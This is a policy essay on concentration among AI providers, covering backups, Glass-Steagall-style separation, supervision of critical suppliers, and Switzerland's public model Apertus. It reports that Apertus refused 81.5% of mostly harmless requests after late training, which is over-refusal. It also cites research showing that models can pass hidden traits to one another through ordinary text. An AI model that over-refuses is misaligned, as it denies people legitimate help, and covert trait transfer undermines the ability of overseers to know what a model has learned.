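Testing the standby in advance would shorten that gap. A benefits office could keep several hundred old files with known correct answers and run them through the standby every few months, or whenever either provider changes its model. The office would learn which letters the standby can draft unaided and which cases need a person. It should also practise the switch, which could fail if the only employee who knows the password is on holiday.

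A backup service helps only if it does not depend on whatever made the main service fail. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models, so it may repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. If both services run in Microsoft's cloud, a fault there could stop both. A European ministry that has contracts with two American companies is still exposed to an order from the US government.

A second opinion costs more because both models have to read every file. It also catches fewer errors than a buyer might hope, since rival models often give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each misread 50 of a benefits office's 1,000 files. If their errors were independent, they would both misread only two or three. But if they gave the same wrong answer on 20 files, comparing their answers would flag 60 files, 30 misread by the main model and 30 by the second, and miss the 20 shared errors.

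The office would pay for two models and 60 human reviews to correct 30 mistakes. That is worth the expense if each mistake would have cost a family its rent money, but not if the files are press releases. To find the 20 shared errors, the office would also need people to check a random sample of files on which the models agree.

### The failures that editions can contain

Separate editions can stop a failure from spreading if it begins in a part of the system they don't share. A bad instruction written for a public chatbot need not reach a school that has its own system prompt. If the provider keeps a promise not to train on pupils' essays, the essays stay out of the next public model. Separate weights can keep a change made for the military out of the other editions, as long as the provider doesn't use the military edition to write their training data.

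Separate government and school editions share any fault that was already in the base model when the provider made them, unless someone notices it and trains it out of each one. Separate editions also do not protect against the provider's bankruptcy, a government order that covers the whole company, or an owner who wants to change how every version answers.

Of the four products, only Claude Gov appears to have its own weights, and its customers have an unusual amount of money and influence. A school is unlikely to get its own weights, but it could ask for a cheaper alternative, a dated copy of the ordinary model that stays fixed for the school year. Later changes made for a ministry or a bank would then not reach pupils until the summer, when teachers would have time to test the next version. OpenAI already offers dated copies in its government edition, so this would need no new technology.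 However, pupils would also have to wait for improvements, and the provider would need to be able to update the copy mid-year to repair a dangerous fault.

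## Legal separation of AI companies' lines of business

A law could go further than separate editions and require separate companies. Such a rule, called structural separation, forbids one company from operating in two specified lines of business. The United States had such a rule in banking for more than sixty years, and its weaknesses became clear in that time.

### The wall between deposits and securities

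Commercial banks take deposits and make loans, while investment banks help companies issue securities such as shares and bonds, and trade in them. In the 1920s many large American banks did both through affiliated companies. After the stock market crash of 1929, a Senate inquiry led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora investigated the results. According to *The Glass-Steagall Act*, a Congressional Research Service history, the inquiry found that banks referred depositors who asked for impartial investment advice to their affiliates, which unloaded unwanted securities on them. It also found that banks used the affiliates to speculate in the banks' own shares.

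Depositors trusted their bank as an adviser, but another part of the same business wanted to make a sale. Critics worry about a similar conflict in AI companies.

Congress responded with four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, now known as the Glass-Steagall Act. Section 16 stopped banks from dealing in most securities, with exceptions such as US government bonds. Section 21 stopped securities firms from taking deposits. Section 20 barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in securities, and section 32 barred the two kinds of firm from sharing directors. J.P. Morgan & Co., which did both kinds of business, had to split. It remained a bank, and some of its partners and staff left to found Morgan Stanley.

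The act didn't limit the size of either firm, and together they could still do everything the old one had done. For example, a bank could make a loan and sell it to an unrelated securities firm. Separation removed a bank's incentive to mislead its own depositors, but both industries could still lose money on the same bad loans.

### How exceptions wore the wall down

In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates far above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors. Savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms, and banks asked their regulators for permission to sell similar products.

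In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped banks from offering a product much like a mutual fund, warning of "subtle hazards" such as a bank giving customers poor advice for the sake of its fund. The regulator, which had allowed the product, lost partly because it had not explained how it read the Glass-Steagall Act. The Court said judges should give great weight to any reasonable explanation. Regulators then began writing long legal opinions to support each new permission, and the courts accepted most of them.

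The words "engaged principally" became the largest gap in the Glass-Steagall Act. The Federal Reserve decided that a bank's affiliate could deal in forbidden securities if they brought in no more than 5% to 10% of its revenue. At the 10% limit, an affiliate with revenue of $1 billion could earn up to $100 million from them. It could earn more if it also expanded its permitted business, such as trading government bonds. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*, the most active affiliates were close to the 10% limit. In 1996 the Federal Reserve raised the limit to 25%.

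By 1999 the Federal Reserve had approved at least 41 securities affiliates of banks. That year Congress repealed sections 20 and 32 of the Glass-Steagall Act, so one group could again own both a bank and a securities firm. Sections 16 and 21 are still in force, as are limits on transactions between a bank and its affiliates.

### The dispute over the 2008 crisis

Many people blamed the repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act for the financial crisis that began less than ten years later, the worst since the Depression. In 2016 both main American parties promised to restore the act. Wilmarth (2017), in *The Road to Repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act*, called for a strict separation between insured banks and the capital markets. McDonald (2016), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought critics had blamed the repeal too hastily. Michel (2016), in *The Glass–Steagall Act*, went further, arguing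 that Congress had had little evidence for separating the two businesses in the first place.

Much of the evidence supports the sceptics. Many of the losses came from mortgages, which banks had routinely issued throughout the Glass-Steagall years. The act had also never stopped other lenders from making bad loans and selling them to investment banks. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the repeal was probably not the main cause of the housing bubble.

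It also cites a European Central Bank study that is less favourable to the repeal. The study found that securities issued by groups that included a commercial bank defaulted at a significantly higher rate than those from independent investment banks. The banks seemed to have underestimated risks in order to win customers in a market that was new to them, and the study found no sign of the self-dealing that Pecora had uncovered.

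It is equally hard to say how much the legal separation of commercial and investment banking helped while it was in force. Bank runs became rarer after 1933, but the same Banking Act created federal deposit insurance, which gave depositors a more direct reason to keep their money in the bank. Canada never separated the two businesses in this way and had less severe bank runs during the Depression.

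This history suggests that separation works best against harms that arise because one company serves two kinds of customer. It helps much less when two independent companies make the same mistake, such as lending too much against houses or, with AI, training models with the same errors.

### Proposals to separate the layers of the AI industry

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman applied this kind of rule to AI in "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence" (2023). *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, their shorter version for policymakers, divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Cloud companies rent out the computers on which other firms train and run models.

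Sitaraman and Narechania are mainly concerned about companies that compete with their own customers. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power to AI developers and also has a financial stake in OpenAI, so it could offer OpenAI better terms than it offers OpenAI's rivals. They suggest barring cloud companies from businesses that run on cloud computing, such as AI development. They argue that such a ban is easy to enforce because a regulator only has to establish whether a company is in a forbidden business.

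A milder option is a non-discrimination duty, which would let a company own both layers if it treated outside customers as well as its own divisions. The duty would have to cover prices, because a company could otherwise open its service to rivals but charge them more than they could afford. The regulator would also have to keep checking that the company complied.

Sitaraman and Narechania also propose public options for cloud computing and data, meaning publicly run services that compete with private ones, as public libraries do with bookshops. They warn that a programme that only rents computers from the largest cloud companies would strengthen those companies. Switzerland has since built a public AI model.

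The table lists some of their proposals alongside market figures from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Layer | State of competition | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | Serve all customers equally while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% of the world market in 2023 | Separate ownership from the layers above, or equal treatment at public prices; a public cloud |
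| Models | 47 developers of language models in April 2026 | Equal access for application developers; licences for some models; public data |
| Applications | Some firms depend on a rival's model | Register with the model or cloud provider they use |

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, recommends some of the same remedies. In *AI and Market Concentration*, von Thun, Radsch and Nie urge governments to block harmful mergers and partnerships, break up monopolies, regulate cloud computing as a public utility, and make models from different companies work together. The last of these would help a benefits office that wants a second model on standby, because the office would have less software to rebuild if it switched.

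Merger control could also keep domains apart, but it would need a different test. When SpaceX bought xAI, a defence contractor gained a chatbot that was supplied to schools and answered questions about the news. The main test in US merger law is whether a deal would reduce competition, and a rocket company and a chatbot maker hardly compete. British law already has a broader test for newspaper mergers. Ministers can intervene to protect accurate news and a variety of owners, even if readers would pay no more. Regulators could apply a similar test to AI companies by considering which institutions depend on each merging firm.

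### Competition between model makers

The OECD's findings weaken the case for breaking up model makers. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price has risen from two to eight over the past three years, and a developer usually stays in that group for only a few months.

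The OECD is less optimistic about the rest of the industry. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, which few newcomers could match. Almost all the leading models come from the United States or China. AI agents also process far more text per task than chatbots do, so a customer's total bill can rise even when the price per word falls.

Competition may not last, either. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, compare large technology companies to a Venus flytrap, which lures insects before closing on them. In their example, Google attracted phone makers and app developers to Android with open terms, then imposed conditions and fees once Android ran on about three-quarters of the world's mobile devices. Jessica Tillipman warned of a similar trap in the one-dollar government deals.

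Even lasting competition would not prevent what Walzer called dominance, because every provider could still serve all four domains.

### Layers are not domains

Most of these proposals would split companies by stage of the supply chain rather than by type of customer. If a law forced Google to sell its cloud business, the company that kept Gemini could rent computers from another provider and still supply a bank, a ministry and a school with the same model weights, under the same board.

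Layer rules could indirectly help separate domains. A small company that wanted to serve only schools would need to rent computing power, and a non-discrimination duty would protect it from a cloud company with its own education product.

If the same duty to serve everyone on equal terms applied to model providers and covered every kind of customer, a provider could not choose to stay out of defence work. It might also find it harder to keep limits on use like those that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon. Governments would therefore have to decide whether they wanted providers to serve every domain equally or to keep out of some.

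### A ban on supplying both schools and security services

A domain rule might bar any company from supplying AI models both to a country's public schools and to its police, armed forces or intelligence agencies. The main benefit would be that security officials could not pressure the schools' supplier by threatening to take their own business elsewhere. A supplier without security customers would also have less reason to build tools that search pupils' conversations, although the police could still ask a court for the conversations.

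The wording would decide most of the results, as it did with "engaged principally".

| Situation | Would the simple ban prevent it? |
|---|---|
| One provider sells an edition to schools and custom models to the army | Yes |
| Schools buy Microsoft's Copilot and the army buys from OpenAI | No, although both products may run on the same model |
| One person owns two companies, one for schools and one for the army | No, unless the ban also covers owners |
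| The schools' supplier sells to a foreign army | No |
| The army downloads an open-weight model that the schools' supplier published | Unclear, because nobody sold it to the army |
| Pupils use the army's supplier at home | No |

Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by requiring sellers to disclose the base model behind each product and applying the ban to that model's developer. They could also copy section 32 by forbidding shared directors, and limit shared ownership. But each addition would make the rule harder to enforce and take away the simplicity that Sitaraman and Narechania value.

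A ban on companies serving both schools and security services is harder to design when those companies also work for foreign governments. Estonia's schools use OpenAI and Google, which both supply the Pentagon. If the ban covered only work for Estonia's own security services, it would not affect those contracts, and American officials could still press the schools' suppliers. If it also covered work for foreign armies, both companies would have to give up either the Pentagon or Estonia's schools. They would probably give up the schools, since a single Pentagon AI contract can be worth many times the first-year budget of Estonia's school AI programme.

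An exemption for small sales could make the rule ineffective. If lawmakers applied the Federal Reserve's 5% limit to a provider with revenue of $50 billion, the provider could serve the army and still sell schools $2.5 billion of software a year, several hundred times the Estonian budget. A limit on the share of pupils using one supplier would be more effective because it wouldn't grow with the company.

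Definitions of each line of business could also go out of date quickly. A tool that protects a school's network from hackers could count as either an education product or a security product. Mythos was built for general use, but its ability to find software weaknesses made it valuable to banks, spies and hospitals. Regulators took decades to stretch Glass-Steagall's terms, whereas GSA rewrote its AI purchasing clause twice within seven months of the first draft. A law could let a regulator update the definitions, but in banking, regulators used that power to create many of the exceptions.

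Splitting an existing AI company would be easier in one respect than splitting a bank, because both successors could take a full copy of the weights, whereas J.P. Morgan's successors could not both keep the same deposits. The new companies would have separate boards from the first day, so pressure on one would not automatically affect the other. But their models would start with the same faults and would differ only as each company retrained its own.

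A compromise would keep one owner but restrict dealings between its divisions, as US law still does for banks and their affiliates. A provider might have to run its education business as a subsidiary with its own directors, data and release schedule. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest a similar rule for government contracts, which would keep public data separate from a supplier's private data. Such barriers would cost less than a ban, but the parent company could replace the subsidiary's directors.

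### What specialised providers would cost

Separate providers would each have to pay for a model. If training cost $1 billion a year, a general provider with 50 million paying users would need $20 a year from each of them to cover it. A provider that served only 5 million pupils would have to charge each of them $200 a year for a model of the same quality, or spend less on training and give them a worse tutor.

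The school provider could avoid most of that cost by fine-tuning an open-weight model. If fine-tuning cost $10 million, that would be $2 per pupil. No security customer could then make the developer change the schools' copy. But the school, the bank and the army might all choose the same open model, which would again expose them to the same mistakes.

Specialised companies can also be fragile. The Congressional Research Service notes that Glass-Steagall made banks less able to offset bad years in lending with good years in securities. An AI provider that sold only to schools could fail if a government cut education spending, leaving pupils without a service that a larger company could have kept running.

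Legal separation may be worth these costs for a few sensitive pairs of customers, such as a court and the police force whose evidence it assesses. It is harder to justify for a bank and a school, which rarely have conflicting interests in how a model answers. A ban limited to sensitive pairs would also leave a provider with most of its customers to share the cost of training.

### Supervising the suppliers that finance depends on

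Regulators can also supervise companies that many institutions rely on without breaking them up. The European Union does this for finance under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors used the registers to identify critical suppliers. The supervisors considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported essential work, and how easily its customers could replace it.

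In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, as well as Bloomberg and IBM. Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties.

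OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". In January 2026 a parliamentary committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July the Treasury designated the first four, none of them a specialist AI developer: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Stanciuc's *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*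 (2026) reports that the Treasury had found that more than 65% of British organisations used these four for their infrastructure.

A London bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud relies on a supervised company for the computers and an unsupervised one for the model. The bank remains responsible for managing the risks of relying on both. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designated companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents.

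Designating AI developers would help most with outages. Regulators could ask Anthropic how a bank would keep working if Claude suddenly became unavailable, and compare several providers' answers. They could not overrule an American export order like the one in June 2026. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators have even over the cloud companies, because the list covers some firms only through their EU subsidiaries.

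Both regimes also concentrate on whether a service keeps running, so they could miss a model that gave thousands of customers the same bad advice without an outage. British oversight covers only services to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Schools would benefit if a provider made its whole service more reliable for banks, but if it improved only the banks' edition, schools would have no regulator to complain to.

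Criteria like DORA's should stay useful longer than a ban on named products, because supervisors can add a new kind of supplier without rewriting the law. Governments could extend the method beyond finance by requiring schools, benefits offices and hospitals to register their AI contracts and the base models behind them. Officials who combined the registers might find that a supplier that looked unimportant in each sector was critical overall.

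## Switzerland's publicly built model

Regulators can inspect an AI company, but the company still owns its model and decides who may use it. Switzerland has tried building a model with public money instead. In September 2025, the federal universities EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus (Latin for "open"), which anyone can download, run and change.

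Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and its licence allows commercial use. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Later training included about 46,000 examples in Romansh, a national language that companies have little commercial reason to serve because it has only some 60,000 speakers.

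The team also tried to respect the owners of its training text. If a website had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, the team removed its pages from older collections too. To keep the model from memorizing passages, the team used a training method that ignores some of the words in each passage.

### What outsiders can check

The Apertus team publishes its model's training data and code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models but not the training text. Waight and colleagues had to test commercial models with half-finished phrases to find out whether they had learned from Chinese state media. A researcher could search Apertus's training text directly, but at roughly four bytes per token it would fill about 60 terabytes, so most schools and newspapers would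 have to rely on a university to search it.

Researchers can use the copies from earlier training stages to find out when a behaviour appeared. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the current version refused requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5% after the final stages. Some of the requests deserved a refusal, so the second figure overstates the problem. Most of the increase came when the team trained the model to prefer answers that another AI model had rated highly. An agency that gets too many refusals could test the copy from before that stage, an option ChatGPT's users don't have.

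The project's documentation is less complete than its training data. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, a research laboratory in Dublin, gave the project's public summary of that data a C for transparency. In the summary, the team said it had used web crawlers but gave no details about them.

### Who uses Apertus

CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July 2026. It can interpret images and sound as well as text, and has an optional mode for reasoning through harder problems. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

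Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads, although one person can download a model many times and never use it. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments.

The best-documented government use of Apertus is in the canton of Ticino, which uses it to translate administrative documents. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller model for the canton, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider.

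In Basel, the news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own computers to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Its journalists also use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who said one thing and later did another. CSCS offers the model to Swiss academics, and Proton, a Swiss technology company, added it to its consumer assistant in September (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). Apertus is therefore already used in all four domains, though its known educational uses are in universities rather than schools.

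Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has not used Apertus in any client's project. It tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and found version 1.5 more useful than the first version but still too likely to produce claims that its sources did not support.

The project is cheap by the industry's standards. Xu and colleagues put the computing time allocated to version 1.5 at 9 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $18 million, excluding salaries. The five largest American technology firms spent more than 20,000 times as much on capital investment in 2025. But Apertus uses a significant share of the public computing available for research, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about whether it should.

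### How far behind it is

The table gives some of Xu and colleagues' results for the larger Apertus and three smaller models, all with their reasoning modes switched off. Google makes Gemma, and Alibaba makes Qwen. OLMo comes from Ai2, an American non-profit institute that also publishes its training data.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.5, 70B | Gemma 4, 31B | Qwen3.5, 27B | OLMo 3.1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
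| Advanced general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 66.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 79.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 92.0 | 96.2 | 86.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 61.4 |

Google's model has less than half as many weights as Apertus but performs better on knowledge of Switzerland. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a truly open model performs less well because it has to do without some data. That may explain part of the gap, but OLMo is also fully open and does much better than Apertus at mathematics and programming.

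These tests exclude the frontier models that companies sell. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His company builds products on Apertus, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

How much this matters depends on the task. Ticino loses almost nothing. When Xu and colleagues had models translate Swiss government texts from English into German, the smaller Apertus model scored 83.3 on an automatic quality measure and Gemma scored 83.4. A school that wanted a mathematics tutor would lose a lot. So would an office that wanted software for multi-step tasks, where Artificialy says Apertus still trails other open-weight models.

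Apertus is also unreliable on facts. On short factual questions, the larger model answered correctly 23% of the time, gave false information 60% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. A pupil who used it to revise for a history exam, without a textbook to check against, would learn many falsehoods. Connecting it to reliable documents should help, but Liip had done that and still found unsupported claims.

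### The case for public AI

The Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and campaigners, argues in its 2024 white paper *Public AI* that some AI abilities are becoming so important to public life that everyone should have access to them. It says the public should have ultimate control over how these abilities develop, and that what public money builds should permanently remain a public good. Joshua Tan, who helps run a service that offers Apertus outside Switzerland, compares public AI to "highways, water, or electricity", according to Robohub's *Apertus*.

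Apertus does well on access and permanence, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Control is harder to judge, because Swiss voters elect the parliament that funds the universities, but researchers decide what goes into the model. Comparing the model to water has the same weakness as comparing it to electricity, since a model generates its own content.

The Netherlands is building its own model, GPT-NL, with a public budget of €13.5 million. Its developers are the research organisation TNO, the universities' computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which analyses evidence in criminal cases. Apertus uses public web pages unless their owners object, but GPT-NL uses only data whose owners have given explicit permission, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports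 a licensing deal with the country's news publishers.

GPT-NL is at an earlier stage than Apertus. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* says that the Dutch national library and the interior ministry are among those testing a trial version, and that the public version should follow at the end of 2026. Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026) says that 27 municipalities are taking part in another trial, which uses the model in Gem, a virtual assistant for local councils. The publisher DPG Media has tested GPT-NL in a newsroom.

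The Dutch project connects the domains more closely than the Swiss one does. The interior ministry leads it, an institute that works on criminal cases helps build it, and newspapers supply training text and try out the model. There is no sign that the ministry has tried to influence the model's output about the news. But a newspaper that came to rely on GPT-NL, or on income from licensing articles to the project, would have a new reason to stay on good terms with the government.

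### A state-built model in schools

Apertus would have kept working through the American order of June 2026. Neither the American nor the Swiss government can switch off a copy on a computer in Ticino. Mexican newspapers needed a new delivery of newsprint every week when their government controlled the supply, but Bajour could keep using its copy of Apertus for years after a quarrel with the authorities.

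New versions are more vulnerable because the team trained Apertus on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and a ban on chip exports could delay a successor. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

Public ownership does less to prevent shared mistakes. If ministries, schools and the public broadcaster all used Apertus, they could repeat the same wrong answer. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems, so it might not add a different point of view.

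A publicly built model used by schools and broadcasters would also give the state a new way to influence education and the media. Few people object to the state running most schools and setting their curriculum, but a curriculum is public, unlike an AI tutor's answers to each pupil. Before a national vote, the Swiss government sends voters a booklet that includes its own recommendation. If a 16-year-old asks a state-funded AI tutor about the same vote, the answer should not lean towards that recommendation. A public broadcaster would face a similar problem if it used the model to summarise a ministry's report.

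The Apertus team anticipated part of this. It wrote a charter of 11 articles, drawing on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. Of the answers that took a side, 97% were in favour. This result is reassuring about the principles but gives little guidance on how to apply them. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to prevent harm and respect people's choices, but people disagree about what it should do when the two conflict.

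Only the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 went through a final stage of training on the charter. The larger version did not because the stage seemed to make it worse at mathematics, a problem the team later traced to a configuration mistake.

As a safeguard, the model could be run by an independent body with funding fixed for several years and a board that no minister appoints, much as some countries protect their broadcasters. The body could publish every change to the charter and explain why it was made. EPFL and ETH Zurich already have some of this protection through academic freedom. But voters would find it harder to correct an independent body that made bad choices, and its money would still come from the state.

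If there were several public models, each would have less influence. However, each would also need its own computing time and staff, and Apertus already trails smaller rivals even though all of the effort goes into one project. Countries could share the work by using one another's models, though a Dutch model trained on Dutch newspapers would be poorly suited to a school in Lugano.

Letting schools choose would cost less. Suppose testing one model thoroughly costs 50,000 francs, and a canton tests three models twice a year. The annual bill would be 300,000 francs, or 1,500 francs for each of 200 schools, while a school that tested the models alone would pay the full amount. The canton would then decide which models were on the approved list, so schools would also need the right to propose others. Many schools would probably take the first model on the list or a free one, so the choice of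 default is also important.

### Running a company's model locally

A canton that mainly wants a model nobody can switch off can download Gemma or Qwen for free instead of building one, and get better results than Apertus on most tests. It would still need computers to run the model. At two bytes per weight, the smaller Apertus takes up about 16 gigabytes and the larger one about 140. One powerful chip can run the smaller model, while the instructions in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* spread the larger one over four. A canton could afford that hardware for all its schools, but a single village school probably couldn't.

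The canton would inherit the developer's choices along with the weights. Google decided what Gemma should refuse and which sources to train it on, and outsiders can see only the result. Alibaba has to follow China's content rules for public chatbots, and those rules may also have shaped Qwen. A school could fine-tune Qwen on its own material to correct any slant, but it would have to notice the slant first.

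Building a model from scratch does not fully avoid this. To teach the first Apertus how to handle controversial subjects, the team had models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba write sample answers, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored them against the Swiss charter. Qwen models also judged answers for version 1.5. In one test, the team had Apertus criticise its own answers instead. It then followed the charter more closely, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but did about 3% worse on mathematics, so the team kept Qwen as the judge.

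Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up hidden traits from unrelated text written by another model, mostly when the two share a common base. Apertus started from its own weights, so it probably did not pick up traits this way. A judge model can pass on its preferences more openly, through the scores it gives to answers. In some languages Apertus occasionally claims to be a commercial model, plausibly because its training data include text that such models wrote.

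Outsiders can check how Apertus's answers were scored because its team has published the ratings, the prompts and the name of the judge. A critic could repeat the scoring with a different judge and see which answers change, which nobody outside Google can do for Gemma.

A canton may reasonably pick whichever model works best for translation or sorting letters. For a tutor that discusses history and politics with teenagers, it has more reason to accept a weaker model that it can inspect, or to use Gemma for mathematics and Apertus for civics. Either way, it should plan for replacements. The Apertus team advises users to install new weights every six months, partly so that the team can act on people's requests to remove their personal data. Gemma will get a successor only if Google decides to publish one, and Apertus only if Switzerland keeps paying for it.
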